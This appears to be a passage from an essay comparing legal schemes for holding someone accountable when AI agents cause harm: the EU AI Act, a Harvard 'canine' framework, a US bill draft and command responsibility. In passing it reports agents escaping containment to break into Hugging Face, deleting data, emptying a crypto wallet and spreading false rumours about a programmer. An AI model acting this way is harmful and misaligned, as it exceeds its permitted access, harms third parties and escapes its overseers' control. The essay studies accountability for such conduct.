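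The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, have it assessed before sale and watch for problems afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities.

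People or companies take over the provider's duties when they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking emergency patients would become a provider. The original provider would then have to give the hospital information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs.

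These rules put someone in charge of each high-risk system but do not compensate victims. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An injured person can complain to an authority, and someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand that the deployer explain the AI's part in them. Both must use another law to get compensation, and a provider that met every duty may owe them nothing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the case for a new European approach.

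Reed and colleagues doubt that duties alone can control the risks of autonomous agents. A company that uses an agent may not know of a danger because a supplier kept it confidential, the supplier did not know of it either, or it arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. They would keep the user mainly responsible and add duties for the other parties according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is fairer than holding one party responsible for everything. But if regulators had to weigh all four factors after each accident, naming a party in advance would lose much of its advantage.

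Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety rules, such as lifts.

### The Harvard proposal

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI agents roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. Weinstock explains their "canine agentic framework" in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). The framework rates how dangerous an agent is and how domesticated it is, meaning how far someone controls it and can answer for it. Access to money, for example, makes an agent more dangerous.

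| Class | Danger | Owner who can answer | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot offers a discount that the airline does not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

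*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares AI agents to animals. The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but their owners are still accountable. Medieval communities tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Weinstock would prefer to domesticate agents that resemble either one. A bank's website could refuse any agent that lacks the equivalent of a collar identifying its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

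According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have observed that the infrastructure for identifying and registering AI agents is missing. They describe two ways to make agents accountable, which are to tie each one to a legally responsible human or to give it legal personhood and assets that a court could use to pay claims. Weinstock is open to the second and compares it to incorporating a company. Shruti Rajagopalan objects to it in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but in each case it worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Without such a person, an agent with a bank account could pay a claim, but nobody could explain the harm.

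Ownership can also end, as when an agent outlives its owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) compares such agents to domestic animals that have gone feral. When an animal goes feral, its owner no longer answers for the harm it causes, and nobody else does. The paper proposes a technical standard that would keep a named human attached to each agent, much as laws against abandoning animals try to prevent strays.

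An AI agent's owner can remain responsible for it after it escapes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were more like escaped pit bulls than wolves, because everyone knew whose they were. Farrar classes them with wolves because they surprised the people who made them. Under the Animals Act, the keeper of an escaped animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper, and a law on AI agents could adopt the same rule.

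*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting that Act to AI, but identifies a difficulty. Keepers are strictly liable for harm caused by dangerous species, but for other animals they are usually liable only if they knew of the unusual trait that made the animal dangerous. An agent may have behaved well until the day it causes harm. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which agents count as a dangerous species, or victims would again have to prove what the owner knew.

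The Harvard framework also rates agents one at a time. The planner and the maintenance tool would both pass as Pomeranians, since each does routine work under a check and has an owner. They could destroy both copies only by acting together. Regulators using the framework could still identify the firm as the owner, but they would have no warning unless they rated the two tools as one system.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

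A proposal in the US Congress would name the developer as the responsible party. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The sponsors are two Democrats and one Republican. The outline covers frontier AI, the most advanced models, and includes safety requirements, incident reports and civil penalties. States could adopt stronger protections.

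By early December the sponsors had a discussion draft, a text for comment that is not yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government's power to issue emergency orders to stop a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Another Democrat, Lori Trahan, has drafted a narrower bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

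Such a rule best fits cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face was a third party with no contract through which to protect itself, while OpenAI could have improved its containment. The rule fits less well when a developer supplies a model to another company that decides what the model can reach. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic had developed the model, but Railway could limit what a token allowed and PocketOS could keep the token out of the agent's reach. If Anthropic had to pay the car rental firms in full, Railway and PocketOS would have less reason to take those precautions.

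The law's scope would also depend heavily on whether "unintended" refers to actions or consequences. In the two-copy example, the planner erased copy B as its makers intended, but they didn't intend the consequence. A law that covered only unintended actions could miss a composition failure, whereas one that covered unintended consequences would apply much more broadly.

### Command responsibility

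Military law also holds people responsible by role, but it punishes them instead of making them pay. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes by troops under the commander's effective control. This applies if the commander knew, or should have known, that the troops were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated.

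The law professor Chris Jenks applies the idea to AI in the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict). In Jenks's example, two weapons, one with a human pilot and one controlled by AI, each misidentify a school as an enemy command post and attack it. The commander learns of both errors but sends the weapons out again, and they keep attacking the wrong buildings. Jenks argues that the commander becomes criminally liable once they knew or should have known that using the weapon would break the law, and could have stepped in but did not. The first attack would not make the commander liable if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

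AI makes this test harder to apply. A weapon may learn new targets in flight, and armies may want some unpredictability because it confuses the enemy. Developers and testers also build in a tolerance for risk before the weapon reaches the commander, who may not share it. Jenks therefore discusses extending liability to the people who test and approve a weapon, if they knew or should have known of a danger and failed to limit it. If they could not have foreseen it either, nobody would be criminally liable. Jenks points out that the law already accepts this result for human mistakes.

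Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that accountability gaps are inevitable. She argues that targeting errors are usually linked. Programmers choose what the software looks for, other people label the data, an AI system proposes a target, an analyst estimates the civilian casualties and a commander approves the strike. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system for proposing targets, in which a source said that people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. When civilians die, the analyst can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can say that the information looked sound. Both may sincerely believe that somebody else made the mistake.

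Criminal law fits such cases badly because it focuses on one person's act, that person's state of mind and a causal link between the act and the crime. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. She expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that people knowingly took, but warns that they may blame whoever was nearest.

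Bo is right that foreseeable failures in a targeting system should not be treated as bad luck. But prison is a poor remedy for harm that no individual could have foreseen. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom Bo cites, proposes a separate system of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful. Families could then receive compensation without anyone having to prove a commander guilty.

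### Comparing the schemes

The next table applies each scheme to the two-copy example as if that scheme covered the firm's data. The British rules apply only to vehicles, and command responsibility applies only to crimes, so those rows are analogies.

| Scheme | Who pays the customers | Who must explain | Who has a new reason to install the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the firm | The firm | Nobody | The firm, if the lock costs less than everyone's expected losses |
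| Strict liability for the vendor | The vendor | Nobody | The vendor, which could build one in, while the firm has less reason to care |
| Vicarious liability | Nobody, because nobody committed a wrong | Nobody | Nobody |
| British vehicle rules | The firm's insurer | The company authorised to answer for the whole system | That company, and the firm if a lock lowers its premium |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Probably nobody, because routine data maintenance is not normally high-risk | Hardly anyone |
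| Harvard proposal | The firm, as owner | The firm | The firm |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer of the planner's model, if the law covers that model and this loss | The developer, to the government | The developer, which has no access to the disks |
| Command responsibility | Nobody | The head of operations, to a criminal court | The head of operations |

In the last row, the head of operations might escape punishment, because knowing of a 2% risk is not the same as knowing that a loss was about to happen. But the possibility of a trial would still give them a strong personal reason to spend $30,000 of the firm's money.

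Under strict liability, the customers are most likely to be compensated but learn the least about what went wrong. The firm could send each of them a cheque without revealing that it had considered a lock and decided against it. The British system avoids this by separating compensation from investigation. The insurer pays, and the 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. People may speak more freely to such inspectors than to a lawyer trying to prove negligence, and the head of operations would have to tell the inspectors about the estimate.

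Naming a party also helps when the customers would otherwise recover nothing. If a volunteer had written the planner and the firm had used it carefully, a rule that held the deployer liable would make the firm pay, not the volunteer. If agents of two unconnected companies had together deleted somebody's photographs, a rule that held each agent's owner liable would let the victim claim from either company, and the two could split the cost equally unless one proved the other careless. Both results depend on the victim finding out whose agents they were.
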